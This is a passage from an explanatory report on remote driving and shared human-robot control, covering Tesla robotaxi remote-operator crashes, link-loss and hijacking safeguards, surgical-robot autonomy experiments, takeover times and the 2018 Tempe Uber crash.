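- **May 2026:** an operator was getting a car out of a dead-end road in Houston when it hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. Nobody was hurt.

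Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that the first two crashes happened in Austin, with no passengers on board and a safety monitor behind the wheel. Having a person in the car was evidently not enough to prevent them.

Delay is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A 0.3-second delay adds about a metre to the stopping distance at 8 mph and less than 30 cm at 2 mph. A poor view seems the more likely cause, at least in Houston. Tesla calls the person in Houston a "remote assistance operator" in its narrative, but a data field in the same report lists a remote driver or operator, so a search for one term could miss the crash. Tesla does not disclose how often its operators drive remotely, so a crash rate can't be calculated. Electrek points out that every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision, but that is because the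 reports cover only crashes.

The position of the camera may also matter. *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload in Simulated Teledriving of a Vehicle* notes that remote drivers will probably see the road from the vehicle's roof, a view that researchers had rarely compared with the one from the driver's seat. *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* (Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman, 2025) tested a display that draws where the car probably is now instead of where it was when the camera captured the image. It can correct for the car's movement, but it can't show a child who stepped into the road after the last image arrived.

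### When the link fails or someone hijacks it

A remotely driven car detects a lost link when the messages it expects stop arriving. The designer has to decide how long it should wait before braking. If the car waits 0.2 seconds at 50 km/h, it travels almost 3 metres with nobody in control. A shorter wait would make it brake for harmless gaps in the signal.

When the connection is lost, many designs brake to a standstill in the lane. Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* that engineers have paid too little attention to the vehicle behind. Its driver can see a red light or a pedestrian and expect the car in front to slow, but cannot see a lost connection. Brettin and colleagues took about 186,000 starting scenes from drone recordings of cars following one another on a city street. In each scene, they simulated the front car losing its link and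 braking, using two different models of the driver behind.

| Reaction time of the driver behind | Collisions when the front car brakes at 3.41 m/s² | Collisions when it brakes half as hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 8–9% | 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27–47% | 6–7% |
| 2.0 s | 49–73% | 19–35% |
| 2.5 s | 65–86% | 37–83% |

The percentages are not real crash rates, because every scene already has a car following, many scenes are successive moments from the same encounter, and the simulation does not estimate how often links fail. But they do show that braking immediately can be dangerous. Gentler braking helps the driver behind, but the car travels further with nobody steering. Researchers in Munich have proposed a "free corridor", a path the operator keeps clear so the car can stop within it. This protects people and objects ahead, though someone may still step into the corridor after the link fails.

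The car's ordinary driver-assistance features cannot replace the remote driver when the data link is lost. Automatic emergency braking reacts only to an imminent collision, and a Level 2 system needs a driver to supervise it.

Hijacking is harder to detect than link loss. Jamming the signal causes an ordinary link loss, possibly for many vehicles at once. But an attacker who sends false commands leaves the link apparently healthy, so the car's link-loss fallback does not start. An attacker could also replay old video of a clear road, and the operator would steer by it. Engineers can reduce these risks by having the car and the station verify each other's identity, encrypting the messages, and adding time stamps so that each side rejects old ones. Limits on speed and steering that the car enforces itself also help, because they apply to false commands as well as mistaken ones.

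### Driving remotely only where the robot can stop safely

Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) point out in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that a remotely driven vehicle has no backup for a failed data link in places its automated system can't handle. Companies often present teleoperation as the way to get through such places. Suppose a remote operator is driving an automated car through a construction site outside its operational design domain. If the link fails halfway, the operator can't stop the car, and the automated system is in a place it wasn't designed for. The system can serve as a backup only inside its domain, where the car doesn't need the operator.

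Their proposal gives teleoperation an operational design domain of its own. It works as follows:

1. The manufacturer equips the vehicle with a system that can bring it to a minimal risk condition without the link. This may be the automated driving system or a separate one that does nothing else.
2. The manufacturer works out the roads, weather and other conditions in which that system can do so. These set the limits of the teleoperation domain.
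3. As the automated system approaches its own limit, it may hand over to the operator if the vehicle will still be inside the teleoperation domain. Otherwise, it stops safely before the limit.
4. If the link fails while the operator is driving or advising, the onboard system carries out the stop.
5. At the edge of the teleoperation domain, the operator returns control to the automated system if that system can drive there. If not, the vehicle stops while it is still inside.

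In one example, the automated system can drive on a motorway in dry weather. The onboard stopping system can also handle rain, so an operator may take over when it starts to rain. Neither system can handle snow, so an authority might permit the vehicle on that motorway in summer but not in winter.

If the vehicle can stop safely on its own, a lost link interrupts the journey without putting the vehicle in danger. The operating domain then no longer depends on proving that the network will never fail, which is probably impossible because the manufacturer does not control the masts or how many people are using them. British guidance already calls for onboard self-driving capability to bring the vehicle to a safe stop, and describes stopping in a straight line as "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in many driving scenarios". Germany's 2025 regulation on remote driving requires a minimal risk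 manoeuvre but does not specify in detail how it should work.

The main objection is that a company that chose remote driving because it could not build a Level 4 vehicle would still have to bear the cost of building part of one. Brettin and colleagues admit that the stopping system is in effect SAE Level 4, because no driver is available to take over from it. Building that part is still easier than building the whole vehicle, since pulling over safely in a construction site is a smaller task than finding a way through. Another weakness is that an operator can drive out of the domain without anyone noticing. The method also deals only with failures, so the car that hit the tree stump in Houston could have satisfied every step.

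The same rule would be much easier to follow for a slow hospital robot. It can stop within a metre or two in most corridors, so its designers mainly have to identify the few places where it must not stop.

### What evidence does teleoperation need?

The first requirement is to measure the link along the whole route, which for a hospital robot includes inside lifts and behind heavy doors. The measurement should cover the full loop from camera to actuator, because a test of the network alone would have missed about 95% of the delay in the Luxembourg car. It should report the longest delays and the gaps as well as the average, at busy and quiet times. Networks change, so the operator's company has to keep monitoring the link. Hans and colleagues' method for approving new areas, which Brettin and colleagues describe, includes this monitoring and takes the vehicle out of service after a change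 until someone has reassessed it.

Testers should cut the connection where stopping is hardest, for example on a bend or with another vehicle close behind. They need to record how long the robot takes to detect the lost connection, where it stops and what happens around it. A test in an empty car park would miss the rear-end collisions that Brettin and colleagues simulated. Security testers should also try to send false commands and replay old video.

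Operators need to qualify on the particular system and route. Vay's training covers both, and the fall in takeovers over the first 400 km suggests that an ordinary driving licence is not enough. The 400 km figure is not a universal standard, because the trainees varied widely at first and drove one system in one city. A company should set a performance standard that includes late braking and takeovers, and keep a safety driver on board until each trainee meets it.

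Workload trials should use trained operators on shifts of realistic length, with the delays and video quality measured on the route. Questionnaires alone may miss the strain on operators. In the study by Trautmannsheimer and colleagues, the increase in participants' reported mental demand and effort was significant only between the best and worst conditions. The trials should therefore also record steering corrections, missed hazards and reaction times, particularly near the end of a shift.

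## What changes when the operator and the robot share control?

A directly teleoperated robot carries out whatever command reaches it, including a mistaken one. Under shared control, the robot's software may veto a dangerous command, blend its own command with the operator's, or take turns with the operator in controlling the robot. All three designs can prevent accidents or save the operator work, but with any of them the robot may do something the operator did not ask for.

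### Vetoing a dangerous command

A software veto between the operator's controls and the motors blocks commands that it classifies as dangerous. Unattended robots rely on the same kind of safety filter. Surgical engineers build similar limits, called virtual fixtures, which keep an instrument inside a permitted region. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* describes dental robots of this type, in which the dentist holds the drill while the robot arm steadies it and restricts where it can go.

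The operator still chooses the goal, so the robot's veto cannot catch a mistake in that choice. For example, the veto can stop the arm from hitting a medicine shelf, but not from picking up the wrong medicine if the operator chose it.

Conflicts over authority arise because the operator and the robot judge the same scene from different evidence. Feng and colleagues propose measuring how closely the operator's thresholds match the robot's. Suppose an operator would drive up ramps as steep as 20 degrees, but the software blocks anything steeper than 12. They disagree only on ramps between 12 and 20 degrees, so a test that used only gentle and very steep ramps would find no conflict.

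Someone has to decide in advance whether the operator or the robot has the final say when they conflict. A robot's distance sensor is probably reliable for detecting a wall just behind it, but a person is better at recognising that an obstacle is harmless. A designer could let the operator override the robot's veto only at crawling speed, which limits the harm if the operator is wrong.

### Blending two commands

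In a blended design, the robot follows a weighted average of two commands:

u = αu_human + (1 − α)u_robot

Here u_human is the velocity the operator asks for, u_robot is the velocity the software computes, and α is the operator's share of control. The operator has full control at α = 1, and the software has full control at α = 0.

The software can help only if it has an estimate of the operator's goal, which it usually has to infer from the operator's movements. A common approach starts with a list of possible goals and assumes that people move fairly directly. For each goal, the software calculates the detour d, which is the length of the path so far plus the straight-line distance from there to the goal, minus the straight-line distance from the start to the goal. It gives each goal a probability proportional to exp(−d/λ), where λ sets how large a detour counts as normal. When one goal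 is much more probable than the others, α falls and the robot helps more, but α stays near 1 while the goals are about equally probable.

This works badly if the operator has a reason to take an indirect path. Suppose an operator is using a robot arm to fetch one of two medicine boxes. Both are 60 cm ahead of the gripper, with box A 20 cm to the left and box B 20 cm to the right. The operator wants B but first steers left around a bottle, moving the gripper 20 cm forward and 10 cm to the left. That is a detour of 0.3 cm on the way to A, compared with 9.1 cm on the way to B. With λ = 4 cm, the software gives A a probability of 90% and B 10%. If α is 1 minus the difference between the two probabilities, it drops to 0.2.

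The operator now steers towards B at 10 cm/s, while the software steers towards A at the same speed:

| Command | Movement to the right | Movement forward |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 6.0 cm/s | 8.0 cm/s |
| Software | −2.4 cm/s | 9.7 cm/s |
| Blend at α = 0.2 | −0.7 cm/s | 9.4 cm/s |

The arm drifts left towards the wrong box while the operator steers right. If the operator can command at most 10 cm/s, even pushing the stick fully to the right only cancels the drift, so the arm moves straight ahead.

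Whether the software recovers depends on what it uses as evidence of the operator's goal. If it uses the arm's actual path, the drift it caused counts as further evidence that the operator wants A. After one second, the probability of A has risen to about 95% and α has fallen to 0.11. If the software uses only the operator's commands, a second of steering towards B raises α to about 0.5. Setting a minimum value for α also helps. With a minimum of 0.5, the arm would have moved to the right from the start, though at only 1.8 cm/s. The list of goals should include "none of these", because the operator may want a third box that isn't on the list.

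Blending can also turn two safe commands into a dangerous one. If the operator steers left around the bottle and the software steers right around it, the sideways movements cancel and the arm hits the bottle. The blended command therefore needs its own safety check that can block it.

The arm also keeps moving when the operator lets go of the stick. The operator's command becomes zero, but if that command has a weight of α = 0.2, the arm continues towards the software's goal at 80% of the speed set by the software. This is particularly dangerous when the operator has stopped correcting the robot because its guesses are usually right. Supervisors of autonomous robots lose vigilance too, but blending makes inattention harder to notice because a careless push on the stick still produces a smooth, accurate movement. A switch that the operator must hold down would stop the arm when released, although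 people can hold a switch without paying attention.

### Switching control during the task

Some robots can switch between teleoperation and autonomous operation during a task, which researchers call variable autonomy. Chiou (2017), in *Flexible Robotic Control*, tested it in simulation with a wheeled robot that operators had to take through a maze-like arena and back. In one part of the course, Chiou added noise to the robot's sensors, which made its autonomous driving worse. In another part, the operators had to compare pictures of rotated 3D objects, which distracted them from driving. The operators did the course with teleoperation only, with autonomy only, and with the freedom to switch whenever they liked.

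Operators who could switch between teleoperation and autonomy did significantly better on a score that combined completion time with a penalty for collisions. Operators spent about the same time on the pictures in all three conditions. One operator switched 37 times, mostly to take over briefly where the robot drove poorly, such as at sharp corners. In a later test with a real robot in a university building, switching again beat teleoperation on the main task.

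These results are good evidence for switching, but the course favored it. The noise and the pictures came in different places, so either the person or the robot could always drive well. In a hospital emergency, the operator might be distracted while a crowd blocks the robot's sensors.

Chiou also built a controller that could change modes itself. It compared the robot's progress towards its destination with the speed an expert planner would expect, and switched if the robot fell too far behind. In simulation, letting both the operator and the robot switch modes worked better than letting only one of them do so. Participants rated operator-only switching as the hardest to use.

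If the robot can start a mode switch, the operator has to notice it. Mode confusion occurs when a person believes the robot is in one mode while it is in another, so an input may have an unexpected effect. For example, pushing a joystick forward drives a teleoperated robot, but a robot in autonomous mode may ignore the push or treat it as a request to take over. In a safe handover, the old controller stays in charge until the new one accepts control, and the robot stops if nobody accepts.

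Switching also lets one person run several robots, though perhaps fewer than the robots' independence suggests. In *MOSAIC* (Oberacker, Richter and colleagues, 2026), one operator supervised five robots in an outdoor test that imitated prospecting on the Moon. The robots could choose their own tasks, carry out tasks the operator set, or be driven by the operator. The team completed 82.3% of its tasks even though one robot failed completely. The "autonomy ratio" was 86%, but the operator's workload was still 78.2%.

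If the autonomy ratio is the share of time that each robot ran without the operator, these figures are consistent. Five robots that each need a person 14% of the time would keep one operator busy about 70% of the time, and seven would keep the operator busy almost all the time. An operator with that workload would often be helping one robot when another needed a quick intervention.

### Where surgical robots stand

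Surgery has examples of all these arrangements. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed six levels of autonomy for medical robots:

| Level | Division of work | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No autonomy | The robot follows the user's movements | Teleoperated instruments, including those that scale movements down |
| 1: Robot assistance | The user has continuous control, and the robot guides or limits the movement | Virtual fixtures |
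| 2: Task autonomy | The surgeon starts a specific task, and the robot performs it while the surgeon monitors | Sewing a line of stitches where the surgeon indicates |
| 3: Conditional autonomy | The robot generates strategies, and a person selects or approves one | A powered leg that senses that its wearer wants to move |
| 4: High autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | A "robotic resident" |
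| 5: Full autonomy | The robot performs an entire operation without a person | A "robotic surgeon", which they called science fiction |

Vetoes and blending belong to Level 1 because the surgeon steers throughout. At Level 2, the surgeon's control becomes discrete because they hand a task to the robot and may take it back. Moving from Level 1 to Level 2 therefore adds the need for a safe handover.

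Most surgical robots cleared in the US have a low level of autonomy. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) identified 49 surgical robots cleared between 2015 and 2023 by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medical device regulator. They classified 42 as Level 1, four as Level 2, three as Level 3 and none as Level 4 or 5. The Level 3 robots plan and perform bone milling, prostate biopsy and the removal of hair follicles for transplants.

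Not all of the 42 robots at Level 1 share control with the surgeon. Lee and colleagues used a scale with no Level 0, so their Level 1 has to include systems like the da Vinci, which the surgeon controls entirely. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a review, puts most commercial systems at Level 0. Classifications also differ at higher levels. *Surgery 4.0* rates robotic bone milling as Level 4 because the robot cuts by itself, although it follows a plan the surgeon approved. Level 3 seems to fit better under Yang and colleagues' definitions, because the robot makes no medical decision during the cutting.

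Lee and colleagues also found clinical test data for only 19 of the 49 robots, including 13 of the 42 at Level 1 and all three at Level 3. They note that current Level 2 and 3 robots reduce risk by having the surgeon review and choose what the robot will do. That safeguard depends on the surgeon understanding the robot's plan and the robot following it.

### The gallbladder experiments

Research robots have gone further than the cleared ones. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a da Vinci robot to perform part of a gallbladder removal on pig organs outside the body. They divided the task, clipping and cutting two tubes, into 17 steps.

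*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* describes a system with two AI models. The first, a planner, examines recent camera images every three seconds and produces an instruction in ordinary language, such as "grab gallbladder". If it judges that something has gone wrong, it produces a correction instead, such as "move right arm to the right". The second model turns the instruction or correction into about two seconds of movement. A surgeon can share control simply by replacing the planner's instruction with a spoken one.

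The training data came from people operating the robot. *ImitateCholec* describes more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders. In some demonstrations, according to the project page *SRT-H* (2025), the operator deliberately put the robot in a bad situation, such as a missed grasp, and then showed how to recover.

Recovery matters because small error rates add up over a long procedure. If a robot had a 99% chance of completing each step, it would complete all 17 steps only 84% of the time. In the tests, the robot completed every step on all eight gallbladders without human correction, and it had not trained on any of them. ZME Science reports that it corrected itself about six times per procedure. In one case, the clip applier was about to close on both tubes, and the planner redirected it to one.

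During the tests, the robot still paused for people to load clips and change tools, which a surgical nurse would normally do. Axel Krieger, one of the researchers, told Science Friday that the team ran the robot "quite slow so we can intervene if something happens". The robot took about 41% longer than the one surgeon they compared it with. The result is therefore evidence about a robot working under supervision, even though its supervisors didn't need to intervene.

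Eight successes are encouraging but leave a lot of uncertainty. A robot that failed on three gallbladders in ten would still succeed on eight in a row about 6% of the time. The organs also did not bleed or move with breathing, though the robot still performed well when the team used red dye to imitate blood. The planner was 95% accurate at detecting when a correction was necessary but only 70% accurate at choosing the right one, so a surgeon who relied on it would need to watch the corrections particularly closely.

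### Appendectomy in live rabbits

Another group has since tested a learned system in live animals. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot on 849 recordings of a surgeon removing the appendix from four live rabbits with ordinary hand-held instruments. The robot then attempted the operation on four other live rabbits and completed it in three. In those three, it worked from the first grasp to the final cut, using an electrically heated instrument, without the surgeon touching its arms' controls.

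The surgeon and the robot shared control throughout. The surgeon positioned the instruments, handed control to the robot, and pressed a key to tell it which phase of the operation it was in. The surgeon could take back control at any moment.

The researchers originally wanted software to infer the phase from the camera. In an earlier test on a rabbit cadaver, the software typically concluded within about 11 seconds that the robot had reached the final phase, cutting. In the live animals, its estimate matched the surgeon's choice only 24.6% of the time. In simulations, the robot completed the full approach to the tissue in 13 of 16 attempts when given the correct phase, but in only four when given the phase that the software inferred from video. The number of attempts in which an instrument strained dangerously against its entry point rose from three to eight. Having the surgeon press a key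 to indicate the phase takes little effort and is much safer than relying on the software's inference.

The robot also had a strict veto on the heated instrument. Current could flow only if all five of these conditions held:

- The robot's request for current was strong enough.
- The robot had made the request twice in a row.
- The jaws of the cutting instrument were closed.
- The system was armed.
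- An operator's safety switch allowed it.

The logs show that the jaws were closed at every recorded moment of heating, which totalled 10.8 seconds. In the fourth rabbit, a different safeguard stopped the operation before the robot touched any tissue. The surgeon had handed over one arm in an awkward joint position, which triggered a monitor on the joint limits. The surgeon finished by hand. Yee and colleagues attribute this failure to the controller instead of the learned system. That distinction is useful for engineering, but a patient would still have needed a surgeon at short notice.

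All four rabbits survived the week of observation. Under the robot's control, the instruments never strained against their entry points by more than 0.84 mm, well within the 5 mm limit. Every breach of that limit during the day happened while a person was teleoperating. The comparison favours the robot, but it controlled the instruments for only about 66 seconds in total. It also began two of its three successful operations with two of six position readings outside the range in its training data. The check before handover evidently didn't strictly prevent such starts, and these two successes don't show that ignoring it is safe.

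### Testing the veto, the inference and the handover

None of the following tests is necessary for a directly teleoperated robot, because its software does not alter the operator's commands.

Testers can check a veto by commanding the robot to do things it should refuse. They should drive it at person-sized obstacles at full speed, cover or dirty its sensors, and send dangerous commands just as control passes between the operator and the robot. If the robot blends the operator's commands with its own, they should check the combined command as well as the two inputs. They should also count how often the veto blocks harmless commands, because operators learn to override a veto that does this frequently.

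Software that infers the operator's goal needs to be tested on cases where the obvious guess is wrong. The operator might start towards one object and turn to another, want something not on the software's list, or let go of the stick halfway. Useful measurements include how far the arm travels towards the wrong object and how long the operator takes to regain control. An average success rate could hide failures in these cases if most test movements were direct.

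Testers can check whether operators know who has control by pausing a simulated task at random moments, asking who is steering, and comparing the answers with the log. Feng and colleagues suggest a similar measure, the share of a robot's judgements that operators interpret correctly. The tests should include switches in control that the robot starts, and should record how quickly operators respond after each one. Operators need to be tired or busy in some tests, because an alert volunteer who expects a switch will probably notice it.

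Shared control has to be described separately for each function, because one robot may veto some of the operator's movements, blend others with its own and perform a few by itself. *The robotic PIANO*, a review of human factors in robotic surgery, recommends that every automated function come with a statement of where it may operate, how it hands over control, how it can fail, who may override it and who is accountable. The FDA's September 2026 draft guidance on surgical robots partly overlaps with this recommendation. Its topics include system stability, latency, control of instrument motion and training (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*).

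## Can a person reliably supervise a robot that usually works?

Under supervised autonomy, the robot does the work and the operator has to notice when it goes wrong. The surgeon in the rabbit experiments did this for about a minute in total. The supervisor of a car or a delivery robot may have to do it for hours while nothing happens. People are bad at this and miss rare failures that come without warning, although most respond to a clear alert within a few seconds. A supervisor is therefore a reasonable backup when the robot detects a problem early and alerts the supervisor, but a weak one when the robot fails to detect the problem.

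### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms, that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The rest is mostly watching for failures and taking over when one occurs, and automation makes both harder.

Taking over is harder because unused skills fade. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. The takeover also happens when something is already wrong, so it demands more skill than ordinary operation, and the operator has little time to work out what is happening. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to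 get a feel for the process, but someone who must respond within seconds can't prepare this way.

Watching also fails, because people's attention lapses. Bainbridge cited experiments from 1950 on vigilance, the ability to keep paying attention, and concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

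The supervisor may also be unable to check the machine's decisions. When a computer uses more information than a person can, and does so faster, the person can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. For example, the supervisor of a hospital robot can see it approaching a visitor but may not know whether it has detected the visitor until it brakes or fails to brake.

A company cannot avoid these problems by hiring unskilled people to watch. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates Bainbridge's point that such monitors would not know what to look for and would be useless in a takeover. Bainbridge also warned that later supervisors of automated plants would lack the skills of the first ones, who had been manual operators. The same could happen to a robot company that promotes its teleoperators to supervisors and later hires supervisors who have never driven the robot.

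### Watching the road or waiting for a request

A driver at SAE Level 2 has to keep watching the road, while a person at Level 3 only has to respond when the system signals them to take over. A test driver in a Level 4 prototype has the same job as a Level 2 driver, since nobody yet knows which failures the prototype will detect.

A takeover has five stages, and a delay or mistake at any of them can make it fail:

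| Stage | What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | A signal or a visible hazard tells the person that something is wrong | The system does not detect its own mistake |
| Attention | The person looks up from what they were doing | They are asleep or absorbed in a film |
| Understanding | They work out where the hazard is and what the vehicle is doing | They see a stopped car but miss the cyclist beside it |
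| Decision | They choose to brake, steer or leave the system in control | They choose to swerve into an occupied lane |
| Action | They move their hands and feet to the controls and use them | They have to put down a phone first |

The two levels differ mainly in the first stage, because a Level 2 driver may have to spot the hazard unaided. A test that times responses to a loud chime therefore provides evidence about Level 3, but little evidence about whether a driver would notice a silent failure at Level 2.

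### How long does a takeover take?

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defined takeover time as the interval from the takeover request, or from the start of a visible hazard, to the moment the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies reported 520 average times for different groups and conditions, with a mean of 2.72 seconds, a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds and a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

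The standard deviation here describes how much the averages differed from one another. Individual drivers varied more than that. Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same studies:

| Change in conditions | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Having more time available | +1.35 s |
| Having closed eyes beforehand | +1.19 s |
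| Taking over for the second time instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Getting a sound or vibration instead of only a visual request | −1.41 s |

The results for closed eyes and for the type of request each rest on five or fewer studies. Drivers take longer when they have more time, so a slow takeover is not always a bad one. The longest average, almost 20 seconds, came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which drivers had no reason to hurry. People with time to spare may check their mirrors and adjust their seat first, which is probably safer. Some of the fastest takeovers involved dangerously hard braking or steering.

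Newer work gives more reason to distrust a single figure for takeover time. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites Eriksson and Stanton's finding that non-critical takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, with a few very slow ones, and repeats their case for reporting the full distribution. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, notes that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. Only five of the 129 studies in the earlier analysis used a real car.

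### Why the mean is the wrong design figure

Collisions come from the slowest takeovers, which an average can hide. Suppose that 95 of 100 drivers respond in 2.3 seconds and the other five take 10.3 seconds. The mean is 2.7 seconds, almost the same as in the 2019 analysis. If a designer allowed 7 seconds, more than twice the mean, one driver in 20 would still respond too late.

The driver also has to act before the time to collision runs out, because the vehicle needs room to stop. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a simulator experiment in which a car travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway issued the request to take over 7 seconds before it would reach a crash. At that speed, the crash was 194 metres away. A car braking at 8 m/s² needs about 48 metres to stop, so the driver would have to start braking within about 5.3 seconds of the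 request.

Published averages can also leave out the worst cases. Zhang and colleagues point out that a participant who never responded has no time to include in the mean. They found that groups with longer means also had more varied times, so the mean gives some indication of the spread. But a crash may depend on a response slower than 99.999% of the others, such as that of a driver who has fallen asleep, and no study of 20 or 30 people can measure that. Earlier reviews had suggested that a fully distracted driver needed at least 7 seconds, or that 10 seconds was adequate, but Zhang and colleagues declined to recommend any general figure.

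### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The automated system was driving, and one operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), combines the car's data with video of the operator.

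| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle", and predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, at first a stationary one | Still looking down |
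| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision, and holds back emergency braking for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1.0 | Still holding back the brakes | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when she takes the wheel | Starts to steer left, at 39 mph |

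The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software failed even though the sensors had detected the pedestrian in good time. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not tell that she was moving across the road. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they feared that false alarms would cause violent braking. During that second, the system relied on the operator to step in but did not alert her. After the delay, it was designed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision completely, and by then it was too late to do so.

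The car had another safeguard, Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, but Uber switched these off while its own system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements. Its automatic braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British test centre recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car. In those tests, the car either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

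The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the pedestrian and respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, and the operator had to begin full braking within the next 1.9 seconds to stop in time. The average takeover time for Level 2 systems in the 2019 analysis was slightly longer, at 2.14 seconds. However, participants in those studies had their hands and feet off the controls,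 while Uber told its operators to keep theirs hovering over the wheel and brake. Even braking slightly too late to stop would have reduced the speed of the impact.

### Misconduct or complacency?

The NTSB said the operator watched television at the wheel deliberately, but it also described the long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which is poor monitoring of a system that rarely fails. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the operator had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode. As a system improves, looking away has consequences less often, and the supervisor becomes more likely to miss a failure when it happens.

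Uber had good reason to expect this behaviour. It had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule in the 11 months up to February 2018, even though its managers rarely checked the video from the cars. About five months before the crash, it also stopped putting a second person in each car. The second person had noted unusual events on a laptop but could also have spotted a hazard or reminded the driver to watch the road. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes.

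### Do the remedies work?

After the crash, Uber installed cameras that sound a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor. The NTSB said the cameras began to address the problem, but gave no measurements of whether operators then watched the road better or caught more failures.

If such a camera had sounded a chime after 3 seconds, the operator would have heard it about 3 seconds before the impact. She would have had about one second to look up, understand the scene and press the pedal, because the last moment for braking to a stop was about 2 seconds before the impact. The camera would probably have helped more 23 minutes earlier, during the 26.5-second glance, because a report of that glance might have led someone to end the drive. A camera also measures only where the eyes point, so it may not detect that an operator is looking at the road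 while thinking about something else.

The evidence for alerts is better. Earlier on the same trip, Uber's system had warned the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. In the 2019 analysis, a takeover request cut the mean takeover time by 0.58 seconds. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies of Levels 2 and 3, reports a much larger reduction of 64.7%. Both analyses found that requests shorten takeover time, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

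A staged alert begins gently and grows stronger if the person does not respond. Zhang and colleagues excluded studies that gave several takeover signals at different times, so their results cannot show whether a staged alert works better than a single strong one. No alert helps with a hazard that the system has not recognised. In the simulation, Volvo's collision warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before the impact, less than the 3 seconds the operator had needed earlier. Automatic braking did not depend on her response.

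Practice makes people faster, at least in the short term. Drivers took over about a second sooner the second time, but the second request usually came in the same experiment, when they may have been expecting it, so this does not show that a practice session still helps six months later. Bainbridge recommended that operators control the process by hand for a short part of each shift or, failing that, train on a simulator. She warned against making the automation fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. Training cannot replace attention. Uber's operators had practised with motorised dummies that stepped into the road, and the NTSB ruled out lack of knowledge as a factor in the crash.

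Shorter shifts reduce fatigue, but they would not have prevented this crash. The operator had been on duty in the car for about 45 minutes, and the system had been driving for only the last 19 minutes, which is within Bainbridge's half-hour limit for sustained attention. The NTSB found no evidence that she was tired. Uber's later limit of 4 hours in the driver's seat, with a break after 2, would have allowed the whole trip. Uber's other changes relied less on the supervisor. It kept Volvo's automatic braking switched on, removed the one-second delay and lowered its top testing speed from 45 to 25 mph. The case for these changes is strongest because they still help when the supervisor is looking at a phone.

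### The October 2026 proposals on handing back control

For a session in Sydney in October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a non-profit organisation, proposed changes to how an automated driving system approved under UN Regulation No. 185 hands control back to a person. As GlobalAutoRegs summarises them, a handover that the system starts would go as follows:

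1. The system may tell the person in advance to get ready. This notice does not count as the start of the handover.
2. When the handover starts, the system gives a visual signal together with a sound or vibration, and continues until the handover ends. It also suspends any activity, such as a film, that the vehicle offers only while it is driving itself.
3. If the person does not begin to re-engage within the expected time, the signals become stronger or more frequent.
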